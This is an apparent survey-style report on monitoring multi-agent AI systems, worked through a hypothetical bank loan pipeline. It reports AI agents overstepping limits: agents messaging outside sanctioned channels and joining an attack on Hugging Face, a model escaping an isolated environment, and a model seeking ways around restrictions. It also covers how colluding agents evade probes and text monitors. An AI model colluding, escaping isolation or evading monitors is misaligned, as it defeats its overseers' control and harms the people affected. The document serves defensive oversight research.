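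Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) give a larger, hypothetical example in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. It comes from a threat-modelling exercise in which a generative AI model proposed the threats and an expert reviewed them. A company has 45 customer-service agents, 15 each for general support, technical problems and customer accounts, and a separate team monitors each group. One week, general support passes 13% of its contacts to the technical agents, up from the usual 12%, and the technical agents refer 19% to senior specialists, up from the usual 18%. The account agents' figures are also close to normal, so all three teams report an ordinary week. But 8,100 of the week's 45,000 contacts (18%) circulate between the groups because the customers' problems are partly technical and partly about billing. Each of these contacts takes five agent steps where one or two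 should be enough.

The scenario's figures are inconsistent. Every circulating contact starts when general support hands it to the technical agents, but 13% of 45,000 is only 5,850. The technical group's listed outcomes also add up to 100% without any transfers to the account agents, so thousands of these transfers would have stood out in its own figures. But a smaller loop could stay hidden. If 450 contacts a week circulated, general support would see a rise of one percentage point and consider it normal. The company could find the loop by counting the handovers in each trace and looking at the contacts with five, without reading any messages.

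Makins and colleagues ran the most direct test of agent-by-agent monitoring against collusion, which *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) summarises. They split an attack across several instances of a model and got it past monitors that checked one instance at a time. The attack no longer worked reliably when the defender knew which instances belonged together. This supports the argument that some failures appear only between agents, and suggests that linking the records may matter as much as adding monitors.

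### Catching the harm at the final action

One objection is that agents can only do harm through actions such as sending an offer or refusing an application. A bank that checked every action might not need to examine the messages behind it. The rules for trading algorithms take this approach to orders.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested how well a late check catches errors that spread. They built a chain of four agents for financial analysis. The first agent extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a report, and the fourth reviews the report without access to the filings. They planted 346 wrong figures in the first agent's output across 140 questions and tried to detect them at each stage.

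| Detector | Errors found in the first agent's output | Errors found in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without the correct figures | 72.0% | 50.9% |
| A program that compares numbers with the correct ones | 91.9% | 67.1% |

The error becomes harder to detect because it changes form. A wrong cost figure becomes a growth rate and then part of a sentence about supply problems, so a checker has to work backwards to recover the original claim. The last agent had no filings to compare the report with, so it could check only whether the text was internally consistent.

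In another experiment, Singh and Pawar compared checks at every handover with a single check at the end. With no checks, 60.7% of the planted errors remained in the final report. The check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%, while checks at every handover reduced it to 16.2%. The check after the first agent caught 75.4% of the errors, nearly as many as all the checks combined (76.9%).

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of early checks. The check at the end could flag an error, but nothing in the experiment could correct the report afterwards. A bank can hold the offer after a late alert. The detection rates are therefore a fairer guide, and they show that even a program with the correct figures missed about a third of the errors in the final report.

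Early checks also lowered the rated quality of the reports from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5, mainly because the next agent often removed the incorrect figure without using the correction. This happened in 87 of 266 interventions. More than a third of the planted errors disappeared without any checks, so errors do not always spread. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) proposes an amplification factor that is above 1 if errors grow along a chain of agents and below 1 if they shrink. The bank could calculate this factor to find out whether its agents tend to correct one another's mistakes or add to them.

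These numbers come from agents that handled company accounts one after another, so they may not apply to a loan system in which agents call one another. But the mechanism would be similar. An offer of 8,000 euros over three years contains nothing about income, so a check on the offer alone cannot find the misread payslip. The check would have to follow the trace back to the payslip itself.

The objection is weaker for the translator. The refusal is correct for an income of 1,822.50 euros, so reapplying the lending rule would confirm it. If the agents refuse too many freelancers, the harm appears only when somebody compares many refusals, each of which followed the rules. For collusion, the bank could hold a suspicious offer at the last step, but it would need both agents' histories to recognize it.

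The objection is right that the bank should intervene at the final action, since that is the last point at which it can prevent harm. But the bank cannot ignore the exchange, which often contains the evidence needed to judge that action.

### Reading the models' internal activations

Even a complete record of messages may contain too little evidence to detect some collusion. Language models can hide information in ordinary-looking text, and in one set of test runs that Rose and colleagues used, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Researchers have therefore looked inside the models for evidence.

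A language model computes its text through many layers, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations to predict something about the model, such as whether it is lying. A monitor that uses a probe may therefore detect information that influences an agent's behaviour but never appears in its messages.

HELIOS, Rose and colleagues' detection framework, scores each agent with a probe and then combines the scores. Combining them is more complicated than taking the highest score, because the monitor does not know which agents are working together, or how many. A system of n agents has 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, so the four loan agents have 11. One approach is to calculate, for each group, how many times more probable the scores would be if that group were colluding than if no agents were, and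 to use the largest ratio. Rose and colleagues know of no single test that works best for every group size and signal strength.

Mohsin and Rahman use a simpler formula to find the most suspicious group C:

S(C) = (average score in C − average score of the other agents) / √(1/size of C + 1/number of other agents)

Suppose the bank's probe scores were 3.0 for the intake agent, 2.6 for the credit agent and 0.2 for each of the other two. For the intake agent alone, S is (3.0 − 1.0) / √(1 + 1/3), or about 1.73. For the intake and credit agents together, it is (2.8 − 0.2) / √(1/2 + 1/2), or 2.6. Adding the decision agent lowers it to about 1.50. The pair has the highest value, so the monitor would flag those two agents.

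A monitor that runs this test after every message has many chances to raise a false alarm. Rose and colleagues describe a standard statistical solution. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. After each new observation, it multiplies the score by the ratio of the observation's probability under collusion to its probability under honest behaviour. If the monitor raises an alarm only when the score reaches 100, the chance of a false alarm at any point in an honest run is at most 1%. This limit depends on an accurate model of honest behaviour. Even with one, the bank could get 20 false alarms a day from 2,000 honest applications.

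### How well HELIOS works

To test their detectors, Rose and colleagues created NARCBench, a benchmark with three parts. In the main part, a committee of agents discusses one of 50 scenarios from 17 fields, and in some runs certain agents have instructions to collude. The researchers trained their probes on these discussions, then applied the probes without further training to six different kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review, and to blackjack games in which agents count cards and signal to one another in public.

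They report results as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen collusive run a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the blackjack games, the best detection method for each of the four open-weight models they tested reached 0.99 to 1.00. Models that read only the transcripts could not tell collusive games from honest ones without examples of the signals. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet examples from the probes' training data, it caught 11 of 20 collusive runs.

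The impressive blackjack result comes from using the best method for each model, and no method was best on every task. A bank would have to choose a method before it knew which kind of collusion to expect.

Rose and colleagues also tested the probes in other researchers' environments, where agents had colluded without being instructed to. This emergent collusion is a more relevant concern for banks, since few will tell their agents to collude. The probes transferred only partly, and Rose and colleagues conclude that probes trained on instructed collusion may miss some signals of emergent collusion.

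### Three pitfalls in testing collusion monitors

Mohsin and Rahman give a reason to be cautious even about the instructed cases. In existing benchmarks, every colluder was instructed to collude and no honest agent was. A probe could therefore score highly by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it.

To separate the two, they built a benchmark of 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. In the committee task, three to eight agents discuss a decision over four rounds and then vote. Some agents get an instruction to secretly steer the group towards the wrong option. Others get the same instruction plus a note that they have decided to refuse. The monitor has access to the public messages and the activations, but not to the instructions or the colluders' private channel.

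The NARCBench probe could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's best probe, which was trained with examples of refusers, separated them perfectly. When they removed the instruction and private messages from the text the model processed, the probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The unfamiliar input may explain part of that drop, but the probe had clearly relied heavily on the instruction.

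Another pitfall is scoring a run after the vote. A rule that only checked for votes for the colluders' preferred option reached an AUROC of 0.990 without access to the model, but it detected nothing before the vote, when a warning would have been more useful.

The researchers also question comparisons in which probes easily beat monitors that read text. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote, so text monitors had little to find. With a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of the runs without collusion, the monitors caught these shares of all attempts before the vote:

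| Monitor | What it reads | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| NARCBench method, retrained on the new benchmark | Activations | 6% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Public messages | 20% |
| Best language-model judge | Public messages | 25% |
| Probe trained on colluders and refusers, among others | Activations, largely reflecting the instruction | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | Activations, largely reflecting the decision | 45% |

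For the last probe, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same instruction and let them choose whether to follow it, so the probe could not use the instruction to tell them apart. Its AUROC stayed at 0.73 when the researchers removed the instruction, which suggests that activations contain some trace of an agent's decision. But the probe missed more than half of the attempts, so it is not enough to rely on as a monitor, and adding more training examples did not improve it.

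A probe that recognises instructions may still be useful when the company cannot see the instruction, for example because an attacker hid it in an uploaded document. It may also detect a goal trained into the model. In one test, the probe separated agents with a hidden goal from honest ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995), but at its original threshold it also flagged 21% of honest runs. The company would need to set a new threshold using its own honest traffic.

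The gap between probes and text monitors might be smaller at the bank. The committee monitor could not see the private channel, but the bank can record the instructions and messages of its own three agents. On another team's recordings of emergent collusion, in which the agents discussed their plan openly, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a simple count of words reached 0.89. A company should therefore search its messages for open signs of collusion before it invests in probes.

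### Why a company that rents its model usually cannot use probes

Probes need access to a model's activations, which most companies that deploy agents do not have. They send text to a model company and get text back, while the activations stay on the model company's computers. Mohsin and Rahman note that their probes therefore cannot be used on systems built on closed models. The bank also cannot use them on the vendor's identity agent, which it can observe only from outside, whatever model the agent runs on.

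The bank could run an open-weight model on its own machines and record the activations of its three agents, but it would then have to maintain the model and retrain the probes when the model changed. Alternatively, the model company could run a probe and send the bank only a score for each message. The model company would need to know which messages belonged to the same application, and the bank would have to trust a score it could not reproduce.

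Even for a bank with full access, a probe may work less well against agents that try to avoid detection. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents about the monitor and instructed the colluders to evade it, the probe caught 55% of attempts, down from 87% at the same threshold. Most of the loss came from a general drop in scores, so a new threshold recovered much of it. They did not test agents trained to evade the probe.

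### Borrowing from the control of human cartels

Authorities have ways to deter and detect collusion between people without knowing what anyone is thinking. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort these methods into five groups and look for counterparts for AI agents. In the table below, the counterparts for sanctions and whistleblowing come from their paper, and the others apply the same ideas to the loan system.

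| Measure | Example among people | Possible version for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016 | Take away an agent's access to tools or shared memory |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | MAN revealed the truck cartel and avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros | Give a separate agent the task of reporting suspicious coordination |
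| Monitoring and auditing | Electricity regulators screen bids for suspicious patterns | Compare the credit agent's estimates with those of an independent model |
| Market design | Container-shipping companies had to stop announcing future price intentions | Restrict messages to approved fields, which leaves less room for signals |
| Governance | Agencies rotate staff who oversee the same firms | Replace the model behind one agent from time to time |

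Sanctions and leniency probably transfer least well to AI agents. A fine deters a company because the company wants to keep its money, but an agent built on a fixed model does not learn from a penalty unless someone retrains it on that penalty. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing agents colluded less as the penalty for high prices rose, and hardly at all when the penalty was large. Those agents learned continuously from rewards, unlike most language-model agents in business use.

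It is also difficult to decide which agent to punish. In the "settled household" example, the intake agent wrote the phrase and the credit agent responded to it, and neither action would have been enough alone. If the credit agent is restricted and later replaced with a slightly different version, the bank has to decide whether the restriction still applies. Idowu and colleagues regard both attribution and the changing identity of agents as unsolved problems.

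Screening and market design look more promising because they do not depend on an agent's motives. Competition authorities use statistical screens to choose which cases to investigate more closely, and the bank could do the same. If the credit agent's estimates were consistently lower than an independent model's whenever the summary contained a certain phrase, an analyst could examine those traces. Restricting the summary to approved fields would remove the phrase, although agents could still hide signals in the permitted values.

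A screen cannot show whether coordination is harmful. The phrase "settled household" might help predict repayment, and the bank might have approved its use if asked. Idowu and colleagues warn that overly strict measures could discourage useful cooperation, which is the reason for having several agents.

### Messages outside the approved channels

Restricting messages to approved fields helps only if agents use the channels where the restriction applies. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an internal OpenAI evaluation of AI agents' hacking abilities in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging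 Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was not a customer deployment, so it is weak evidence of how often a bank's agents would do something similar, but it shows that a monitor of approved channels may not cover all the traffic between agents. Some of the agents' transcripts recorded the discovery of the board and the agents' reasons for joining the attack. A bank that monitored only the approved exchanges, without also checking each agent's transcript, could miss such evidence.

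## When monitoring records prove compliance

A bank that records every message between its agents may still be unable to prove that it followed the law, because a record that is reliable in every technical sense can lack the fact that a court or regulator needs.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to borrow 8,000 euros over three years. She earns 2,500 euros a month, but the intake agent misreads her payslip and records 1,500. She also uploads a hospital letter as proof of her address. The credit agent estimates a 9% risk that she will not repay. The bank's limit is 6%, so the decision agent refuses the loan, and she asks the bank why.

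For each event, the bank's log contains the time, the agent, the type of action and any risk estimate, but not the content of the messages.

| Property | What it means | The log of this refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every relevant event has an entry | Matches a separate record that the gateway keeps |
| Unaltered | Nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them | Passes a check against a value that an outside auditor holds |
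| Attributable | Each action leads back to an agent and to the person who authorised it | Identifies the agents and the head of consumer lending, who approved their use |
| Able to answer the legal question | The record contains the facts on which the answer depends | Contains the estimate, but not what went into it |

The log is complete, unaltered and attributable, but the bank cannot use it to answer her. It shows that the estimate of 9% was above 6%, but not whether the estimate was high because of her income, her debts or something in the hospital letter.

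In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific main reasons for a refusal, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors they considered. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) argues that a score nobody can trace to identifiable factors does not meet this duty, however accurate it is. An EU applicant who used her right to an explanation under the AI Act would probably learn just as little from this log.

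If the log had linked the estimate to an income of 1,500 euros, the bank could have told her that her income was too low. The figure was wrong, but this reason would have accurately described what the credit agent considered, and she could have replied with her payslip.

### A hash chain with three entries

The usual way to detect changes to a log is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before. The fingerprint is a short value calculated from the entry's content. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, uses the standard function SHA-256 to calculate each fingerprint from the previous fingerprint, a sequence number and the content.

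SHA-256 takes too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a much weaker formula. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 10, adds the number in the new entry, divides the total by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint. Suppose the bank now logs the figures as well.

| Entry | Event | Number | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint | Own fingerprint if entry 2 contained 2,500 |
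|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application arrives (euros) | 8,000 | 0 | 46 | 46 |
| 2 | Intake agent records income (euros) | 1,500 | 46 | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | Credit agent returns risk (%) | 9 | 20 | 15 | 24 |

For entry 2, the sum is 10 × 46 + 1,500 = 1,960, which leaves a remainder of 20.

After the woman complains, an employee changes 1,500 to 2,500 to hide the misreading. A checker recalculates the chain from the start and gets 50 for entry 2, where the log still has 20. If the employee replaces the 20 with 50, the check fails at entry 3, which still contains the old value. So the employee has to change everything from entry 2 onwards, and the chain then ends with 24 instead of 15.

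Someone with full control of the log can do that, and the rewritten chain will pass. The only remaining evidence is a copy of the original last fingerprint, 15, held by someone outside the bank's control. Deleting the last entries is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents in genetic design, includes a similar chain. According to its description, a log with its last entries missing looks the same as a shorter log that is complete. The outside party should therefore also keep a count of the entries.

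Digital signatures help detect tampering by an intruder who lacks the key, but not by a bank that signs its own log. Few agent systems have even this much protection. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades records as unprotected, append-only, hash-chained or signed, in increasing order of protection, and found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches it surveyed.

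### False entries and missing entries

The original chain in the example passes every check even though the woman never earned 1,500 euros. A fingerprint shows that an entry has not changed, not that it was true when the software wrote it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing fingerprints on a blockchain and states that this method can show that a record existed and has not changed, but not who wrote it, whether anyone authorised the action or whether the content is correct.

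A chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* was written by a developer of Asqav, a tool that signs agents' logs. It concedes that Article 12 does not mention tamper-proofing, but claims that any system with a signing key outside the agent's reach, a receipt for every action and a chain of receipts will satisfy what Article 12 is "getting at". This claim is too strong, because Article 12 calls for logging events that help to reveal risks and support monitoring, and a perfectly signed chain could omit those events or record them in too little detail to be useful.

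A better test of completeness is to compare the log with a record that neither the agent nor its operators write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the invented example of a firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments and passes verification, but the mail gateway's log shows four, a discrepancy that the signed log alone would not reveal. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

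Zhao also proves the general point that no check on a log can distinguish between two histories that produce the same log. For example, if an agent sends an unauthorised email and leaves it out of its log, the log is identical to the one it would have kept had it not sent the email. A preprint that Zhao cites offers some experimental support. In it, a hash chain over the log kept by an agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

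The bank could compare the logs of the loan system's agents with the gateway's record and the loan ledger, checking for entries missing from either side. Even if everything matched, the comparison would cover only events that pass through the gateway or reach the ledger, so it would miss a file that two agents shared on an ordinary disk.

Disproving a claim of compliance takes less evidence than supporting one. Suppose the bank claims that every loan offer in March followed a successful identity check. If the record of identity checks is complete, one offer without a prior successful check disproves the claim. To support the claim, the bank needs evidence that it has found every offer and that each one followed a successful check. If some of that evidence is missing, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable" rather than that the bank broke its rule. Zhao would have the company commit to the rule and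 its version, the period, the records and their writers, and the test for a verdict before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise, the bank could narrow its claim after seeing which offers failed. Nobody has yet tested the method on a real deployment.

### Tracing an action back to a person

In an ordinary application, a user logs in and the log links each action to that session. With several agents, every request may carry valid credentials and still not be traceable to a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this the attribution gap. It cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments.

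MCP and A2A do not close the gap. *AIP* (2026), which proposes its own identity protocol, claims that MCP and A2A define how agents communicate but not who the agents are. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains more precisely that MCP's authorisation rules and A2A standardise how the two ends of a connection authenticate themselves and what broad permissions they have, but not the authority for a particular operation.

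The bank therefore has to record each delegation itself. For the credit report in the refused loan, the records might look like this.

| Delegation | From | To | Task and limits | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Head of consumer lending | Decision agent | Approve or refuse loans up to 50,000 euros under version 12 of the lending rules | January to June |
| D2 (under D1) | Decision agent | Credit agent | Estimate the risk for this application | Until the application closes |
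| D3 (under D2) | Credit agent | Credit bureau's tool | Supply one report on this applicant | Ten minutes |

An investigator who starts with the bureau's report can follow D3 to D2 and D2 to D1. She also needs each step's inputs and outputs, and the result of any permission check made at the time. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) adds a record of which agent produced which part of the final result. Without that record, she would know that the head of lending had authorised the system, but not where the wrong income figure came from.

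The chain ends with a person who gave standing permission months earlier and never saw this application. That can be enough for attribution, but it is not evidence that anyone reviewed the refusal.

Where the bank does require individual approval, the record must show what the person approved. In one of Zhao's examples, a user confirms an email in the agent's chat window, but the firm's policy requires its authorisation server to hold a permission for that recipient and attachment. The server holds none, so the email violates the policy. Likewise, a loan officer's click that only the agent recorded is weaker evidence than an approval that a separate server recorded for a named applicant and amount.

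Permission can also become outdated before it expires, for example if the applicant withdraws while the credit agent's access to the bureau is still valid. The trace therefore has to include the withdrawal.

Several proposals would have each agent, or the software around it, sign its own step. In *HDP* (Human Delegation Provenance, 2026), a token carries the original human authorisation down the chain. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) covers handovers between companies and would let an investigator establish which company released an exact output and whether the delegating company had authorised that handover. Such schemes work only if every participant signs, and Surapani and colleagues note that this cannot always be enforced. Even a full set of signatures shows only that the holder of a key delegated authority, not that the head of lending understood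 that a hospital letter might reach the credit agent.

### Decisions without a single log

One source of difficulty is what Solozobov calls "decision diffusion". An agent system splits a task into smaller decisions, so no single event contains the whole decision. In the refused loan, the intake agent decided which income to record, the identity agent whether the documents matched, and the credit agent how risky the applicant was. The decision agent then compared one number with a limit, so its log is accurate but covers only the last and simplest step.

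Evidence is also fragmented because each agent keeps its own records, often in a different format and with no shared case number. When a task ends, the software may discard the instructions and working notes that explain why the agent acted. A trace identifier can link only the records that the software kept.

Guda and colleagues encountered this in a real system that checked the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. Its tool logs were good enough for fixing software faults, but auditors who started from a case number could not reliably find the documents and policy checks behind that applicant's outcome. After the team made every tool call carry the case number, internal auditors could reconstruct the full chain of calls. The team also had to use records of the messages between agents, rather than of the calls to the language model, as its main audit evidence. This is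 a practitioners' account without published data, but it is direct evidence that messages between agents can matter for compliance.

Solozobov lists six kinds of information that a decision record should hold, such as the decision's context, its logic and any human override. He then counts how many each system design produces without extra instruments. Systems of fixed rules produce five, combinations of rules and machine learning three, machine learning with human review one, and groups of language-model agents none. He assigned these scores by judgement, without measuring anything. Still, they suggest that it would be sensible for the bank to have ordinary software compare the estimate with the limit, so that this part of the decision is fully reproducible.

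Asking the credit agent to explain itself is less reliable. Solozobov warns that a language model can cite reasons that had no effect on its output. The bank should therefore log which inputs the agent received and which checks the software ran. It should then test the agent's explanation against that log.

His proposed extensions, which nobody has built, include linked traces for all agents. They would improve four of the six kinds of information but make none fully available. He also thinks Article 12 is hard to satisfy when no single log captures a decision. But Article 12 does not require a single log, so linked logs may be enough.

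### Which questions a record can answer

Linked logs still do not guarantee an answer. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, sets out what else a record needs, in an argument with four premises:

1. Some legal findings are yes-or-no facts about particular events and how they relate to one another.
2. A record can answer such a question only if its contents determine the answer. If two histories would leave the same record but have different answers, nobody can find the answer there.
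3. The answer depends on the legal category of an event or item, such as "health data", and on a relation, such as where the data came from or whether a permission was valid at the time.
4. A bare log of actions, times and permissions contains neither the category nor the relation.

Janssen concludes that a log alone cannot establish these findings, however well the company protects it from tampering. The argument applies to questions like these in the case of the refused loan.

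| Question | What the bare log shows | What the record also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did health data reach the credit agent? | The identity agent sent it a note | That the note contained health data taken from the letter |
| Could a person have stopped the refusal? | The refusal went out at 10:03 | Who had the power to stop it, and how long they had |
| Was the identity agent allowed to open the letter? | It opened the letter | Who gave permission, for what, and whether it was still valid |

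The second premise is hard to dispute, and Zhao's proof about omitted emails relies on the same idea. The fourth is true mainly because Janssen defines a bare log that way. If the bank stores full messages, a lawyer who reads "ward 4B" can recognise health data without a label. Janssen allows for this by accepting the information in any equivalent form, and concedes that the criterion may be trivial if companies' records already contain that information. The criterion's practical importance therefore depends on how much of the information is missing from real logs. Guda and colleagues describe a system that lacked the necessary links, but one case does not show how common the problem is.

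Janssen has designed an experiment to test whether the missing information matters to experts. One panel would get only a log of actions, a second would also see how data moved, and a third would get legal categories as well. If the first panel answered questions about relations as well as the third, the criterion would be wrong or trivial. As of July 2026, he had not recruited the panels.

The criterion also excludes explainability and discrimination, which both matter in lending. It covers the question "Did the credit agent receive an income of 1,500 euros?" but not "Why did the bank refuse me?" Discrimination is excluded because finding it usually depends on a pattern across many applicants.

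The record also cannot capture what happens inside a model. It may show that health details reached the credit agent, but not whether they changed the estimate. The bank has a stronger case if it can show that no health details reached the agent by any route, because then they could not have affected the estimate.

### Evidence of compliance and the duty itself

A record needs both the category and the relation to prove compliance, but these are not sufficient, because someone may have labelled the data wrongly or selected only the convenient entries. Even an honest record only supports a finding of compliance. Janssen treats it as evidence towards the human oversight and monitoring duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, not as fulfilment of them. For example, a record might show that a loan officer had the power to stop the refusal and 20 minutes to do so, but the bank would still have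 to show that she had the training and support to use that power.

Guda and colleagues propose testing the evidence before a decision takes effect. Software tries to reconstruct the basis for the decision from the case number, and sends the case to a person if anything is missing. They prove that a case passes exactly when it meets five controls, including current policy and limited tool access. The proof assumes that no agent can call a tool or model outside the controlled path. The researchers derived the controls from the law themselves, so passing is not a legal ruling. In the refused loan example, the test could have held back a decision that the bank could not explain. But it would not have caught the wrong income, because the record of where a figure came from can be complete even if the figure is false.

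*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum by the developer of the monitoring tool Vaara, also separates evidence from a verdict. It argues that effective oversight of agents requires a recorded decision for every consequential action. In a reply, Remy Wehrung objects that the company must first justify the permissions it gave an agent. The developer answers that outsiders can check such a justification only if they can see what the agent did. In the case of the hospital letter, a full trace could show that the identity agent passed on the name of a ward, but the bank would still have to explain why it let that agent send free text to the credit agent.

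## What monitoring can show about safety

A company can prove that it followed the law without showing that its agents are safe. Suppose the intake agent reads an annual bonus as monthly pay on payslips from one large employer. The bank logs every event, links the entries and keeps them for years, so it meets every logging duty in the AI Act. Over three months, it still lends to 40 people who cannot afford the repayments. The log contains all 40 wrong figures, but no logging duty requires anyone to compare them with the payslips. The bank may be in breach of other rules, such as those on accuracy.

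A second bank compares every summary with the payslip before it sends an offer, and its loan officers correct any mismatches. A storage fault deletes the bank's logs after five months, one month short of the legal minimum. The bank has broken the law, but no applicant is worse off. The breach affects safety only indirectly, by removing evidence that the comparison worked.

### The parts of a safety case

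*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use such reports. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Because the argument is tied to a context, a case for consumer loans would not cover mortgages, even if the same four agents handled both.

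For the loan system, a small part of the case might look like this:

- **Claim:** at most 1 in 20,000 applications ends in an offer calculated from a wrong income.
- **Argument:** the intake agent records a wrong income in at most 1 in 1,000 applications. An automatic comparison with the payslip catches at least 95% of those errors. At most 1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000 therefore get through.
- **Evidence:** tests on 5,000 payslips before release, a trial of the comparison with planted errors, and records from actual use.

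The claim can be false even if each piece of evidence is sound, because the multiplication assumes that the two steps fail independently. A blurred photograph, for example, might mislead both the agent and the comparison software, so that more errors get through than calculated.

### What monitoring adds to the case

The automatic comparison is a monitor that also acts as a safeguard, because it holds an offer when the figures differ. The value of such a safeguard depends on the response to its alerts. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Diario TI reports in *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) that the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026)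 that OpenAI has also built a control that stops further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop command. A 15-minute delay may be short enough to limit the damage from a training run, but it is too long for a loan offer.

Monitoring can also test the assumptions the company made before release. If the bank tested the intake agent on clean scans and the monitor shows that a third of applicants send phone photos, the test results no longer support the safety claim. The bank can learn this before anyone is harmed.

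*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a trial in which some OpenAI employees used a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and their use of it was monitored. The model often kept looking for a way around restrictions that had stopped earlier models, and the existing tests had not captured that behaviour. OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests and added a monitor that judges the whole sequence of actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and reviewers judged all the missed ones to be low in severity.

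The replay is weak evidence that the new monitor works, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind and a model does not always repeat its behaviour in a replay. The evidence for the first finding is much stronger. Monitored use disproved the assumption that the old tests covered the behaviour that mattered.

### A failure rate from a month without failures

Monitoring can also measure how often an agent fails, but a safeguard cannot count the errors it misses. The bank needs a second check to count those errors, preferably one that works differently from the safeguard. Suppose that after each decision, the bank compares the income recorded in the application with the salary payments in the applicant's bank statements. In 30 days it handles 60,000 applications and finds no offer calculated from a wrong income.

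This does not mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the applications are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n applications is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 60,000 applications, the bound is 3/60,000, or 1 in 20,000. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a month without a failure would have been less than 5%, so the result is just enough to support the bank's claim.

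That calculation assumes that the second check finds every failure. If its recall is only 60%, the bank would detect failures at a rate of 0.6p, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(0.6 × 60,000) = 3/36,000 = 1 in 12,000

The month's results are unchanged, but they no longer support the claim at this level of confidence. The bank would now need 100,000 applications, or 50 days' worth, without a detected failure.

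Monitoring cannot practically confirm very low failure rates. To support a claim that failures occur at most once in a million applications, the bank would need three million applications without a failure, even with perfect recall, and that would take more than four years. A clean record can therefore support a claim about misread incomes, but it offers little support for a claim about an event that must almost never happen.

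### When the calculation breaks down

**Correlated failures.** Suppose the 60,000 payslips come in 300 layouts of 200 payslips each, and the intake agent either always reads a given layout correctly or always misreads it. The bank then has only 300 independent observations, so the bound on the share of misread layouts is 3/300, or 1 in 100. A single misread layout could affect hundreds of applicants.

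Real cases are usually partly correlated. A standard approximation from survey statistics divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With 200 payslips per layout and a correlation of 0.1, the 60,000 applications are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1 in 960. The bank cannot estimate the correlation from a month without failures, so it has to justify a value with other evidence. It should also expect agents that run on the same language model to share some weaknesses.

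**Model updates.** The bound applies only to the system that handled those applications. If a supplier replaces the underlying model on the 31st day, the bank can no longer assume that the rate is the same. If it restarts the count, it has 2,000 applications after the first day, which gives a bound of about 1 in 670. Some of the old evidence may still apply, for example if the update did not change how the model reads documents, but the bank would have to test that. If the model were updated every month, the bank could never get a bound much below 1 in 20,000. A change in the applicants or their documents has a similar effect, even if the software stays the same.

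**Unknown recall.** To estimate recall, the bank has to review cases that the monitor did not flag. OpenAI does something similar in the layered system described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). For much of the activity it monitors, the first layer consists of probes on the model's internal activations. *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that a random 5% of the activity that this layer does not flag still goes to the next layer.

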